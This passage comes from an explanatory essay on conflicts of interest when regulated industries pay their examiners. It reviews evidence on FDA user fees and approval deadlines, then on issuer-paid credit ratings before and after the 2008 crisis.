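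Drugs approved at the last minute may be different to begin with. Reviewers may finish early when they find nothing worrying and take all the time available when a drug is difficult. To address this, the researchers matched near-deadline drugs to similar ones approved at other times, but they could match only on characteristics they had recorded, which did not include reviewers' private doubts.

*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, went further and argued that the 2012 paper contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. It reported that after correcting both, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had already written the agency's reply to the 2008 study, so he was defending his employer's record, much as Carpenter was defending his own record.

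A separate group also found a deadline effect, which makes it more believable. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Ross and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biologics approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that safety problems were almost twice as frequent among those approved near a deadline. It also found fewer problems among products that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. This fits poorly with the view that speed itself is dangerous, since a review that ends early because the case is clear may be safe.

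Regulators also rush when no specific policy sets a deadline and no company has paid for a decision by a certain date. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, describes surges of drug approvals at the end of the month and the end of the year in many countries. Drugs approved during these surges went on to have more adverse effects, even after the researchers allowed for the disease, the size of the market and priority status. If rushing to meet informal deadlines leads to worse decisions, rushing to meet PDUFA deadlines probably does too.

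### Benefits and harms together

Even if deadlines led the FDA to approve some dangerous drugs, PDUFA may have saved more lives than it took, because patients also got good drugs sooner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and two colleagues estimated that faster approvals were worth $7 billion to $11 billion to drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers, or $14 billion to $31 billion altogether. They converted this total into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved. They compared that with at most 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that companies submitted under the first two versions of PDUFA and later withdrew for safety reasons.

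On these figures, even the lowest estimate of the benefits exceeds the highest estimate of the harms. This result depends heavily on four assumptions.

1. PDUFA deserves credit for the whole acceleration beyond the earlier trend. If approvals would have become faster anyway, the benefit shrinks.
2. Sales show what a drug is worth to patients. That may be wrong where doctors choose the drug, insurers pay for it and nobody yet knows how well it works.
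3. A year of life is worth $100,000. The researchers did not count lives saved by particular drugs. Their totals match the dollar benefit divided by this value, and at $200,000 a year the number of years saved would halve.
4. Withdrawn drugs account for the harm. Drugs that stayed on sale with a new boxed warning also injured people, and a drug that does nothing can harm a patient who takes it in place of one that works.

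The first and third assumptions alone would not easily reverse the result. If a year of life is valued at $200,000, the lowest estimate is still 70,000 years saved, against at most 56,000 lost. The fourth assumption could matter more, because boxed warnings are several times as common as withdrawals. Even so, a large benefit from faster access is plausible, because every patient who takes a good new drug gains from getting it earlier, and only a small share of new drugs prove dangerous enough to withdraw.

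But this estimate measures the value of speed, which would be the same if taxpayers had paid for the reviewers. It supports spending more on drug review but doesn't show whether industry should pay for it.

### Why the payer's effect is hard to isolate

In 1992 the FDA got new money, the prospect of more staff, deadlines it took seriously, and a clear message from Congress to hurry. AIDS activists and other patients had been demanding faster decisions for years. Any difference between drugs approved before and after 1992 reflects the combined effect of all these changes, along with changes in the kinds of drugs companies were developing and in doctors' ability to detect side effects.

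The effect of the fees is hard to isolate because they applied across the industry, with a few exemptions, which left researchers without a good comparison group. One exemption covered drugs for rare diseases, and Berndt and colleagues found that these drugs took about as long to approve as others after adjusting for priority status. This suggests that paying the fee does not buy an individual company a faster review. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample includes years before the fees existed, and because an agency that depends on the industry as a whole might treat exempt and paying companies equally well.

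The most recent review of this research found only 15 empirical studies, published between 1990 and 2025, of factors other than clinical evidence that might affect FDA decisions. Craven (2026) describes the review, by Robin Forrest of the London School of Economics and his colleagues, in *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors*. Two-thirds of the studies used the speed of approval as a stand-in for the quality of the decision, but speed alone can't show whether the FDA became lenient. Forrest and his colleagues want researchers to ask instead whether approved drugs bring patients a meaningful benefit.

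Some of the reviewed studies found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease was prominent, the media paid attention, or patient groups were wealthy. These political pressures would exist even if Congress funded the FDA entirely. Other studies found that the FDA usually followed its advisory committees' advice, and was usually more cautious than the committees when it disagreed with them. This is some evidence against leniency, although the FDA has also been consulting the committees less often.

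Forrest and colleagues think the thin and mixed findings reflect the difficulty of measuring informal influence, "rather than the absence of influence". They are right that a failure to detect influence does not show that there was none, but people who already distrust the fees cannot count that failure as evidence of influence.

### The payer or the deadline?

Those who think the fees captured the FDA rely partly on what its staff have told outsiders. In 1998, Public Citizen surveyed the FDA physicians who reviewed new drugs and found that they had opposed 27 of the drugs approved in the previous three years. That number is worrying, but managers in any agency sometimes overrule reviewers, and are sometimes right to do so. Without a similar count from before the fees began in 1992, we can't tell whether the fees contributed to these approvals.

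Later critics point to particular approvals, such as that of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which Ramachandran (2022) cited in testimony to Congress on the renewal of the fees. The FDA approved the drug despite serious concerns from its own advisory committee. It relied on an unvalidated surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure that had not been shown to predict whether patients do better. Industry capture might well explain the decision, but so might pressure from desperate families, since patient groups had campaigned for the drug.

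The evidence fits deadline pressure better than general leniency caused by dependence on the companies' money. General leniency should have increased safety problems among drugs approved at every stage of the review, while deadline pressure should have concentrated them among drugs approved just before a deadline. Two groups of researchers did find more safety problems among near-deadline drugs, though the FDA's economists dispute this finding. The timing of approvals also shifted when the deadline changed, and rushed decisions seem to cause harm even where no fee is involved. A smaller increase in leniency across all approvals could still have gone unnoticed, because the before-and-after comparisons are too crude to detect it.

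Who pays still matters. The FDA had routinely missed the old 180-day limit. The new deadlines worked because the FDA now had enough staff to meet them and because missing them could cost it tens of millions of dollars for staff, according to Carpenter and colleagues. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Carpenter agreed with a critic of the FDA that the agency needed more independence from drug companies.

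In the National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System* (2007), some FDA staff told an Institute of Medicine committee that the source of their salaries made no difference to their daily work. Others felt pressed for time and knew that the agency would have to cut jobs if the industry turned against the fees. Managers said that the deadlines were only targets, which any responsible agency should have. The committee thought that companies would demand changes at the next renewal if the FDA consistently missed the deadlines, and that this would "undoubtedly" put pressure on managers. The industry's influence therefore depended on negotiating the terms as well as on supplying the money. Congress could put reviewers under the same time pressure without industry money by attaching equally strict deadlines to an appropriation.

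The restrictions on how the FDA could spend the fees troubled the committee most. Between 1996 and 2004, the number of fee-funded staff reviewing new drugs rose from 600 to 1,320, while the office that monitored drugs already on sale grew from 52 people to 90. This imbalance could put patients at risk even if no reviewer favoured a company. The committee wanted Congress to pay for the additional safety work out of general taxation or, if it would not, to remove most of the restrictions on the fees.

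## How did issuer-pays work at the credit rating agencies before 2008?

Unlike drug companies, banks selling bonds before the 2008 financial crisis could choose who evaluated their products. They paid for each deal separately, and paid the full fee only to agencies whose ratings they used.

### What a rating does

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay it. The top grade is AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB. These four are called "investment grade", and the grades below them are known as junk. Most grades have finer steps, such as A+ and A−. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that, by some accounts, three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issued about 98% of all ratings.

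Regulation made high ratings valuable even to investors who could judge a bond for themselves. After the Penn Central railroad defaulted in 1970, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote a rule on how much capital brokers must hold against losses. The amount depended partly on the ratings of the bonds a broker owned, and from 1975 only ratings from agencies the SEC recognised counted. Moody's, S&P and Fitch were the first three. Other rules required banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated bonds, or rewarded them for doing so. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* describes how international banking standards let banks hold less capital if they bought highly rated debt.

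The law professor John Coffee (2008) called investment-grade ratings "regulatory licenses" in testimony to the Senate. Many institutions could not buy a bond without one, so issuers, he argued, would keep paying for ratings even if everyone knew the ratings were inflated. A rating from any recognised agency had the same legal effect, so a generous agency's AAA met the requirement as well as a strict agency's.

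### From charging investors to charging issuers

John Moody began selling guides to railroad bonds by subscription in 1909, and for about sixty years the agencies earned most of their money from investors. They switched to charging issuers in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, attributes the change mainly to free copying. Subscribers could photocopy ratings for people who had not paid, and others could infer a rating from the bond's price movements. Subscriptions brought in too little to pay for coverage of a market that was growing larger and more complicated.

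Issuers had good reasons to pay. Investors accept a lower interest rate on a bond whose risk they understand, and the saving was huge compared with the fee. Bush cites an estimate that issuers paid about $1 billion to have several trillion dollars of bonds rated. Issuers could also give the agencies confidential information. Before 1970 the agencies had worked from the same public documents as everyone else, and their ratings did no better than other measures of risk.

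The new arrangement benefited the public because every investor could now see the ratings for free. Charging investors would still have left some conflicts of interest, since an insurer that had to hold highly rated bonds also gained from generous ratings. By 2011, issuers were paying for 99% of the outstanding ratings from agencies that the SEC recognised. A few small agencies, such as Egan-Jones, still charged investors.

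### How a mortgage bond got its AAA

A bank selling a mortgage-backed security could get a better rating by redesigning the security, whereas a company has to become a safer borrower, which may take years. The bank, known as the arranger, gathered thousands of home loans into a pool and sold investors the right to the repayments. It divided that right into slices called tranches. The senior tranche was paid first, and the junior tranches took the first losses. Even a pool of risky loans could therefore support a large AAA tranche, as long as the junior tranches were big enough.

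Suppose that a bank has a pool of mortgages worth $1 billion.

1. The bank proposes a structure. It wants to sell $850 million as AAA, with $150 million of junior tranches to absorb losses.
2. It shows the loans and the structure to several agencies. Each privately gives an "indicative rating", the grade it would publish if the bank hired it. One agency accepts the $150 million cushion, while another wants $200 million.
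3. The bank adjusts the structure. It can enlarge the cushion or replace some of the riskiest loans until the stricter agency is satisfied, or it can drop that agency.
4. The bank chooses which ratings to publish and pays those agencies in full. An agency that it passes over gets at most a small fee for its work.

In this example, the bank would have to turn $50 million of AAA bonds into lower-rated ones to satisfy the stricter agency. If investors wanted two percentage points more interest on those, the stricter rating would cost $1 million a year. So the bank had a strong reason to prefer the lenient agency, whether or not it thought that agency was right. It also had no reason to make the cushion larger than the rating required, so a small mistake in the agency's model could leave the AAA tranche unsafe.

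Banks then pooled tranches of these securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which the agencies also rated. *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* (Lynch, 2009) reports that a single CDO could contain as many as 200 mortgage-backed securities, each backed by thousands of loans. If the agencies had rated the original securities too generously, the CDO could be much riskier than its rating suggested.

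### Why a few banks had so much power

Issuer-pays had existed for about thirty years before the mortgage boom, mostly in a market with thousands of corporate issuers. An agency with 1,000 clients that pay equal fees loses 0.1% of its income when one leaves, but if ten banks supply all its mortgage business in equal shares, losing one costs it 10% of that business. A large bank also brought new deals regularly, so it could quickly punish an agency for a strict rating or reward it for a generous one.

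Companies that issued ordinary bonds sometimes had less power than the agencies that rated them. *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2012) retells a newspaper account of Hannover Re, a German insurer that refused to buy a rating from Moody's. Its finance chief recalled a Moody's official telling him in 1998 that paying "could have a positive impact" on the grade. Moody's rated the company anyway and lowered the rating over the following years, while still trying to sell it the service. A three-notch cut in March 2003 sent Hannover's share price down 10%, although the two agencies it paid still rated it highly.

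The case looks like punishment for not paying, but Moody's may have honestly thought Hannover was riskier than the other agencies did. Unpaid ratings may also be lower in general because weaker companies are less willing to pay for a rating. Agencies would have found it harder to pressure a bank this way over a new mortgage security, because they relied on the bank for data about the loans.

During the mortgage boom, a few investment firms issued most structured securities, which are bonds built from pools of loans. Wang and Xu (2015) similarly argue in *Race to the Top* that this concentration shifted bargaining power from the agencies to the issuers.

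### Catering and ratings shopping

Two mechanisms could have made the published ratings too generous. In catering, an agency gives a bond a higher grade than it believes the bond deserves in order to win the business. In ratings shopping, the issuer asks several agencies for an opinion and buys only the most favourable, which can bias the published ratings even if every agency is honest.

Wang and Xu built a mathematical model of catering. Each agency studies a bond, estimates its value honestly but imperfectly, and decides what rating to offer. The issuer pays a small fee to every agency that offers a rating and a larger "publication fee" only to the agency that offers the highest rating. That agency later loses reputation by an amount equal to the gap between its rating and the bond's actual performance.

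This is like an auction in which the agencies bid with ratings instead of money. In the model, an agency raises its rating above its honest estimate by the publication fee minus an amount that shrinks as more agencies compete. If that amount exceeds the fee, the agency reports honestly. With many competitors, the inflation approaches the full fee, because each agency is willing to give up almost everything it would gain by winning. A higher fee also increases inflation.

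In this model, an agency with no competitors is honest because it receives the publication fee whatever rating it gives. Fulghieri and colleagues instead assume that an issuer buys a rating only if it improves the issuer's borrowing terms. Their agency loses the fee when it gives an unfavorable rating, so it sometimes inflates ratings even without competitors. Having only one examiner is therefore not enough to prevent catering if the examiner's income still depends on its verdict.

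The bias from shopping is easier to calculate. Suppose a bond deserves an A and three agencies rate it honestly. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one grade, meaning one step on the scale, such as from A to A+. All three agencies rate the bond too low one time in eight, and otherwise at least one rating is too high. The highest of the three ratings is on average 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, grades too high. With two agencies the figure is 0.56, and with five it is 1.16.

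The bias grows in proportion to the agencies' disagreement. If the agencies' ratings have a standard deviation of two grades, the best of three is on average 1.7 grades too high. Ratings shopping should therefore matter more for complicated mortgage securities, on which honest analysts can easily differ, than for a well-known company's bonds.

In practice, agencies use similar data and methods, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the bias with three agencies falls from 0.85 grades to about 0.6. But shared errors can also inflate ratings even when the issuer doesn't shop. If every agency underestimates how far house prices could fall, every rating will be too high.

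Investors who demand two ratings get some protection. If the issuer publishes the best two of the three, their average is only 0.42 grades too high. An investor who looks at the lower of the two sees the middle opinion of the three, which is correct on average. Investors could also correct for shopping by subtracting the expected bias, but they would need to know how many agencies the issuer had asked.

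Shopping and catering reinforce each other, because the issuer's freedom to shop gives agencies a reason to cater. They also need different remedies. Requiring issuers to publish every opinion they request would expose shopping, but an agency could still make its opinion more favorable in the hope of getting the next deal.

### Could reputation keep the agencies honest?

The agencies' main defence was that inflating ratings would hurt their own business. Issuers pay for a rating because investors trust it, so an agency that inflates a rating to please one client risks its income from all the others. Suppose an agency's reputation is worth $500 million in future profit and a generous rating would bring in an extra $1 million. If exposure would destroy that reputation, inflating the rating is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below 0.2%.

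Many experts found this convincing. Bush notes that in 2003 the SEC concluded that issuers' influence had not led to significant conflicts of interest. The agencies had committees decide ratings, published set fees, and kept analysts' pay separate from the revenue their work brought in.

The argument becomes weaker when more money is at stake. If looser standards across a whole line of business would bring in an extra $100 million, inflating the ratings is worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. The chance of exposure may also fall in a boom, because rising house prices let struggling borrowers sell or refinance, so few bonds default.

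In Fulghieri and colleagues' model, investors judge a rating agency by how many of its highly rated borrowers default, but they can't always tell an inflated rating from bad luck. Concern for its reputation therefore restrains the agency without making it fully honest, and the model predicts that the agency will inflate more ratings in good times than in recessions. Fulghieri and colleagues also summarise several other models, which identify different ways reputation can fail to keep agencies honest.

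- Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) show that an agency may rate honestly until investors trust it, then use that trust to sell inflated ratings. In their model, a good reputation can be a reason to expect worse ratings later.
- Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) show that ratings become inflated when enough investors take them at face value. An agency then loses little by misleading the few investors who check.
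- In Skreta and Veldkamp's model (2009), the agencies are honest, but issuers shop and investors do not fully correct for it. Concern for reputation can't solve this problem, because no agency has done anything dishonest.

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2011) reply that shopping does no harm if investors are rational, because they will discount the ratings appropriately. That seems too optimistic for mortgage securities. Lynch argues that many investors were unable to do this, even though most buyers were professional institutions. Some may also not have wanted to, because, as Opp, Opp and Harris (2012) argue, a high rating is useful to a bank even if it is wrong when regulators use ratings to set capital requirements.

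Reputation was also one of the few restraints on the agencies. Coffee pointed out that investors who sued an agency had to present strong evidence of fraud before they could obtain its internal documents, which made lawsuits a weak threat. The Senate report adds that the law barred the SEC from overseeing the content of the agencies' rating models.

These models show how ratings inflation could happen. Economists have since tested statistically whether it did, and two official investigations obtained the agencies' internal records.

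### What the investigators found

The SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) describes shortcomings in the ratings process at every agency that SEC staff examined in 2007 and 2008. Some agencies had let key participants in the ratings process join discussions of fees, contrary to their own policies. Two did not appear to stop analysts of structured securities from owning shares in the investment banks that might take part in the deals. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said the agencies had not always managed conflicts of interest properly and had cut corners when short of staff.

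The staff's report also quoted internal emails. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults credit-rating companies* describes an April 2007 email in which an analyst complained that her firm's method captured less than half of one deal's risk, and added that it "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A few months earlier, a manager at the same firm had hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters".

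These emails show that some employees seriously doubted the ratings, but not that a particular bank obtained a particular grade by threatening to leave. The analyst complained about a bad model, which an agency paid by investors could also have had. But an agency that earned its full fee only when a deal went ahead had little reason to delay the deal while it built a better model.

The Senate inquiry produced more direct evidence that the agencies competed over standards. According to a May 2004 S&P email that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released in 2010, S&P had lost a large deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho to Moody's because of S&P's rating criteria. Losing a deal this way gives an agency a commercial reason to relax its criteria, even if nobody orders it to. Other internal documents described the agencies as "beholden" to the investment banks, according to the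 Center for Public Integrity.

The subcommittee's Democratic chairman and senior Republican released its final report together. The report blamed the inaccurate ratings on causes including the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models, and too few staff to rate new securities and monitor old ones. It also blamed rules that pushed investors towards highly rated bonds. From July 2007, Moody's and S&P downgraded the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these mortgage securities and CDOs to junk.

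The investigators selected the most revealing documents from a very large number, so we can't infer from the emails how often commercial pressure changed a rating. The downgrades prove that the ratings were badly wrong, but not that the agencies knew it when they issued them. The records do show that the agencies competed for banks' business and that people who produced ratings knew it. This is much stronger evidence of commercial pressure on individual decisions than anyone has found at the FDA.

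### Issuer-pays on the five features

| Feature | Under issuer-pays before 2008 | Opening for industry influence |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Issuers, for about 90% of the agencies' revenue | Large |
| Who sets the amount | The agency, through a fee schedule and sometimes in talks with the issuer | Moderate |
| Who chooses the examiner | The issuer, after seeing indicative ratings | Very large |
| Whether income depends on the verdict | Yes; an agency earned its full fee only if the issuer used its rating | Very large |
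| What terms come with the money | The issuer's timetable for the sale, and the prospect of more deals | Moderate |

The third and fourth features gave banks most of their power. If banks had paid every agency in full before hearing its rating, a strict agency would have kept its fee for that deal but could still have lost the next one. If someone else had assigned the agencies, banks could not have rewarded leniency with more business, even while paying the fees.

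## Did being paid by issuers make ratings too favourable?

Payment by issuers probably made ratings too favourable, especially for complicated securities and for the clients who brought an agency the most business. It is less certain how much of the 2008 failure this explains, because an agency that expected house prices to keep rising would have overrated mortgage bonds no matter who paid it. The most useful studies therefore compare ratings made with similar information but different amounts of money at stake.

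### The switch of 1974

Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while being paid by different parties. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this difference to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher on average than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A recession or a change in the kinds of companies selling bonds should have affected both agencies, so comparing their ratings of the same bonds rules out most other explanations. It does not rule out an unrelated change inside S&P at the same time.

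S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. This cut the interest on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only among bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit.

S&P clearly became more generous, but it may have been too harsh while investors were paying. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same switch this way. Issuers gave the agencies confidential information, which could have helped them recognise sound companies that outsiders distrusted. Companies that received more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies went on to earn higher profits. These agencies also became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors.

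The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found is inconclusive. Ratings rose where fees were higher, which is suspicious, but confidential information would also make the most difference for companies with weaker credit. Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency can learn more from a client and still give it the benefit of the doubt. Either way, the average change was only a fifth of a category, far smaller than the errors on mortgage securities thirty years later.

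### Going beyond the model

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data that one of the three big agencies had used to rate 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. For each CDO, they could compare how much the agency's own model would have allowed to be AAA with how much the agency actually rated AAA.

The agency departed from its model in the issuer's favour 84% of the time, and on average these adjustments added 12.1% of the CDO to the AAA tranche. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model. In the lowest fifth, the AAA tranche averaged 42.6% of the CDO under the model and 69.4% under the agency's final rating. On a CDO worth $1 billion, that difference would turn $268 million of lower-rated bonds into AAA bonds. In the highest fifth, the agency added almost nothing.

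Griffin and Tang checked several good reasons an analyst might have to overrule the model, including the experience of the CDO's manager and whether the CDO had insurance or extra collateral, but none explained the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades by July 2009, which suggests that the analysts' judgement made the ratings less accurate.

The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA, which set a maximum probability of default. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches it rated before April 2007 met that standard, and most of the rest met only the looser standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that the tranches it rated AAA would have been BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its definition. They put the difference in value at $94 million per CDO, or about $86 billion in all.

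These results weaken the defence that the agencies honestly relied on bad models. The models were bad, but a flaw in a model can't explain why the agency kept rating more debt AAA than its model allowed. However, Griffin and Tang had no data on what each issuer paid, so their study can't show that the agency was trying to win business.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Tang and Jordan Nickerson, comes closer to identifying a motive. When Moody's or S&P had stricter assumptions about a CDO than its competitor did, it tended to adjust its own result upward. AAA tranches rated by both agencies also defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If the agencies had been honest and issuers had simply bought the best opinion, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have defaulted less often. This suggests that the agencies catered to issuers, although ratings shopping may have happened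 as well.

### Better ratings for better clients

If issuers' money influenced ratings, agencies should have given the most generous ratings to the clients who paid them most, whereas an honest mistake about house prices should have helped large and small clients alike.

He, Qian and Strahan studied bond prices and found that investors demanded higher interest on mortgage securities from issuers with a large market share, according to *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015). Investors seem to have suspected that agencies gave big issuers more favourable ratings, and to have charged extra for the risk. If so, some investors were less naive than the agencies' critics suppose. But the evidence is indirect, because investors might have had other reasons to distrust the largest issuers.

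Efing and Hau measured how much securitisation business each issuer gave each agency, which varied a good deal. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more than it gave Fitch. They then converted the ratings on each deal into the extra interest investors would normally demand for that mix of grades, so a lower number meant a better rating.

The main analysis covered 672 deals rated by the three big agencies between 1999 and 2011. It adjusted for late payments on the underlying loans, cash reserves and guarantees, and any lasting characteristics of the issuer. When an issuer gave an agency one standard deviation more business, the extra interest implied by that agency's rating was lower by 41% of the average. This effect appeared for all three agencies. It was larger for deals with many tranches and for deals from the boom years of 2004 to 2006, as the reputation models had predicted.

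The direction of cause is less clear. A bank might take more business to an agency because the agency already viewed that bank's kind of deal favourably. Investors would still be misled, but the agency need not have changed any rating to please the bank. The study also provides little direct evidence about American subprime mortgages, because all but 52 of the deals were European.

There is some direct evidence that commercial staff had a say in S&P's standards. Efing and Hau quote a July 2004 memorandum that the Justice Department used in its lawsuit against the company. The memorandum gave the managers responsible for "the commercial relationship with clients" a role in discussions of rating criteria.

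India provides a cleaner test. A 2010 change in the law required agencies there to disclose what issuers paid them for services other than ratings, such as advice on managing risk. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to compare different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. Agencies that sold a company such services rated it 0.3 notches (steps on the scale) higher than agencies that did not. The more the company paid, the higher the rating tended to be.

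Baghai and Becker then checked whether the paying companies deserved their higher ratings. If consulting had given the agency better information, companies with the same rating should have defaulted equally often whether or not they had bought consulting. Instead, the companies that paid defaulted more often, and the gap widened with the amount paid. The benign explanation of the 1974 switch is therefore hard to apply here. The favourable treatment was also greatest near important thresholds, such as the lowest investment grade.

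The payments in the Indian study were for consulting, which an issuer can easily increase or cut, so ordinary rating fees may matter less. Baghai and Becker mention an American study by Butler and Cornaggia that found no significant link between the fee for a bond and its rating, but had too little data to rule out a moderate effect. The Indian study may understate the problem, since agencies that had to publish their income from each client had reason to be more careful.

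### How bad were the AAA ratings?

The agencies downgraded most of the mortgage securities they had rated AAA to junk. But a downgrade is only a new opinion about a bond's risk, and many of the downgraded bonds went on to pay investors nearly everything they were owed.

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, collected payment records for more than 143,000 securities, almost all backed by American home loans without a government guarantee. By the end of 2013, those rated AAA had lost 2.3% of their value on average. AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with poor credit, lost less. Their average loss was 0.42%, compared with 2.2% for AAA securities backed by prime mortgages, according to a passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Across all grades, losses came to less than $350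 billion, or about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*.

Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating of AAA mortgage securities was "modest", which seriously challenges the usual story that the agencies rated worthless bonds as safe. The finding does not clear the agencies, because Ospina and Uhlig also accept that losses were far larger than anyone should expect from AAA bonds, and that a small share of the securities accounted for most of them. An investor who relied on a single rating could therefore do much worse than average. Losses might also have been larger without the government's rescue of the banks and the very low interest rates that followed.

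More importantly, their results leave out CDOs, which they agree the agencies rated badly. A CDO can be wiped out even when the original AAA securities lose little. Suppose each of 100 mortgage pools has a junior tranche that absorbs any losses between 4% and 6% of the pool, and a CDO buys all 100 of these tranches. If losses reach 6% in five pools and stay below 4% in the others, the CDO loses 5% of its value, which its own junior tranches can absorb. If a national fall in house prices brings losses to 6% in every pool, the CDO loses everything, including the part rated AAA, while the senior AAA tranches of the original pools lose nothing.

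The rating of a CDO depended heavily on how likely analysts thought many mortgage pools were to fail together. Even an agency with no interest in pleasing anyone could have got this wrong, because house prices had not recently fallen across the whole country. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually nobody, including homeowners, regulators and investors, had anticipated what was happening. He had an interest in saying so, but many banks that had kept these securities were also surprised.

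Bad forecasts and payment by issuers probably reinforced each other. When the right assumption is uncertain, an agency can choose the one its client prefers without feeling dishonest. Nobody has convincingly shown how much each contributed to inflated ratings. Studies of favoured clients measure only how much better some issuers fared than others, so they can't detect an error that raised every rating equally.

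### What changed after 2008

Regulators first tried to limit particular conflicts of interest while still letting issuers pay for ratings. A rule the SEC amended in 2009 forbids an agency from rating a security it helped design. Baghai and Becker doubt that this changes much, because issuers can also learn what to adjust from an agency's ordinary feedback during a rating. The SEC acknowledged this but thought restricting feedback would make the process less transparent.

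Another SEC rule requires the arranger of a structured security to give other rating agencies access to the data it gives the agency it hires. Those agencies can then publish their own ratings, which could reveal that an issuer had shopped for a lenient one. But they have to analyse a complicated security without a fee from the issuer.

Senator Al Franken proposed a stronger remedy, under which issuers would still pay for ratings but a board under the SEC would choose which agency gave each new structured security its first rating. The Senate approved the proposal in 2010. The final Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform of financial regulation after the crisis, instead required the SEC to study the idea and then adopt it unless it found a better alternative.

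The SEC staff's study, published in December 2012, set out the arguments on both sides without endorsing the plan. Opponents had said that agencies guaranteed work would have less reason to compete on quality, and that investors might treat an assigned agency's rating as if the government had approved it. They also doubted that a board could tell which agencies were most accurate. The staff recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013, but the SEC never adopted the plan. In 2014 it instead adopted narrower rules, which kept sales staff out of rating decisions and made agencies disclose more about how their past ratings performed.

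The doubt about accuracy was reasonable because highly rated bonds seldom default. A board might wait many years to learn which agency was best, and a boom could make the most lenient one look good in the meantime. The board could have avoided the problem by assigning agencies at random, as researchers have done with auditors, but a careless agency would then have received as much work as a careful one.

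The Justice Department also took the agencies to court. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion, and Moody's settled later. Both admitted that they had not followed their own standards when rating structured securities.

### Slow to downgrade

In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) tested whether the agencies' behaviour improved after the settlements. They studied ordinary company loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's credit rating falls, because the market for mortgage securities had largely disappeared by then.

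With these loans, a downgrade can cost the agency's client money immediately. In 2005, for example, Disney arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion on such terms. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed its interest rate, but a further downgrade to A− would have added up to $225,000 a year. If agencies cared only about the borrower's creditworthiness, this difference should not have affected how readily they made each downgrade.

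The sample covered 1,988 loans to 510 companies. When a downgrade would have raised a borrower's interest rate by one standard deviation more, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a large difference given an average chance of about 2.6%. When the agencies did downgrade such a borrower, they did so about 155 days later than they otherwise would have. They were especially reluctant to downgrade when the client was likely to be profitable for them, or when their own rating determined the interest rate.

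This result concerns downgrades after the borrower had taken out the loan, so ratings shopping can't easily explain it. To test whether companies facing expensive downgrades might be hiding bad news from the agencies, Herpfer and Maturana looked at a sharp fall in commodity prices that visibly hurt some borrowers. The pattern remained, but it did not appear among similar loans whose interest depended on accounting figures instead of ratings. It also held when they followed the same loan over time, which makes it less likely that unusually confident companies had chosen the riskier terms.

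The study found no improvement after the settlements, and the agencies' behaviour was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. The data stop there, so later improvement is possible. The agencies had blamed their errors before 2008 on the complexity of the new securities, but the debt in this study consisted of simple loans to well-known companies.

The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem. The interest they charged above the benchmark rate was about 6% higher when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also more likely to sell those loans, and to sell them sooner. The funds that bought them received less compensation for the risk, so the least informed investors seem to have borne the cost of generous ratings.

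### Would investors do better as payers?

Some evidence supports having investors pay for ratings again. Efing and Hau cite a study by Cornaggia and Cornaggia in which Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by its subscribers, produced timelier and more accurate ratings than Moody's. However, not every comparison shows the same advantage.

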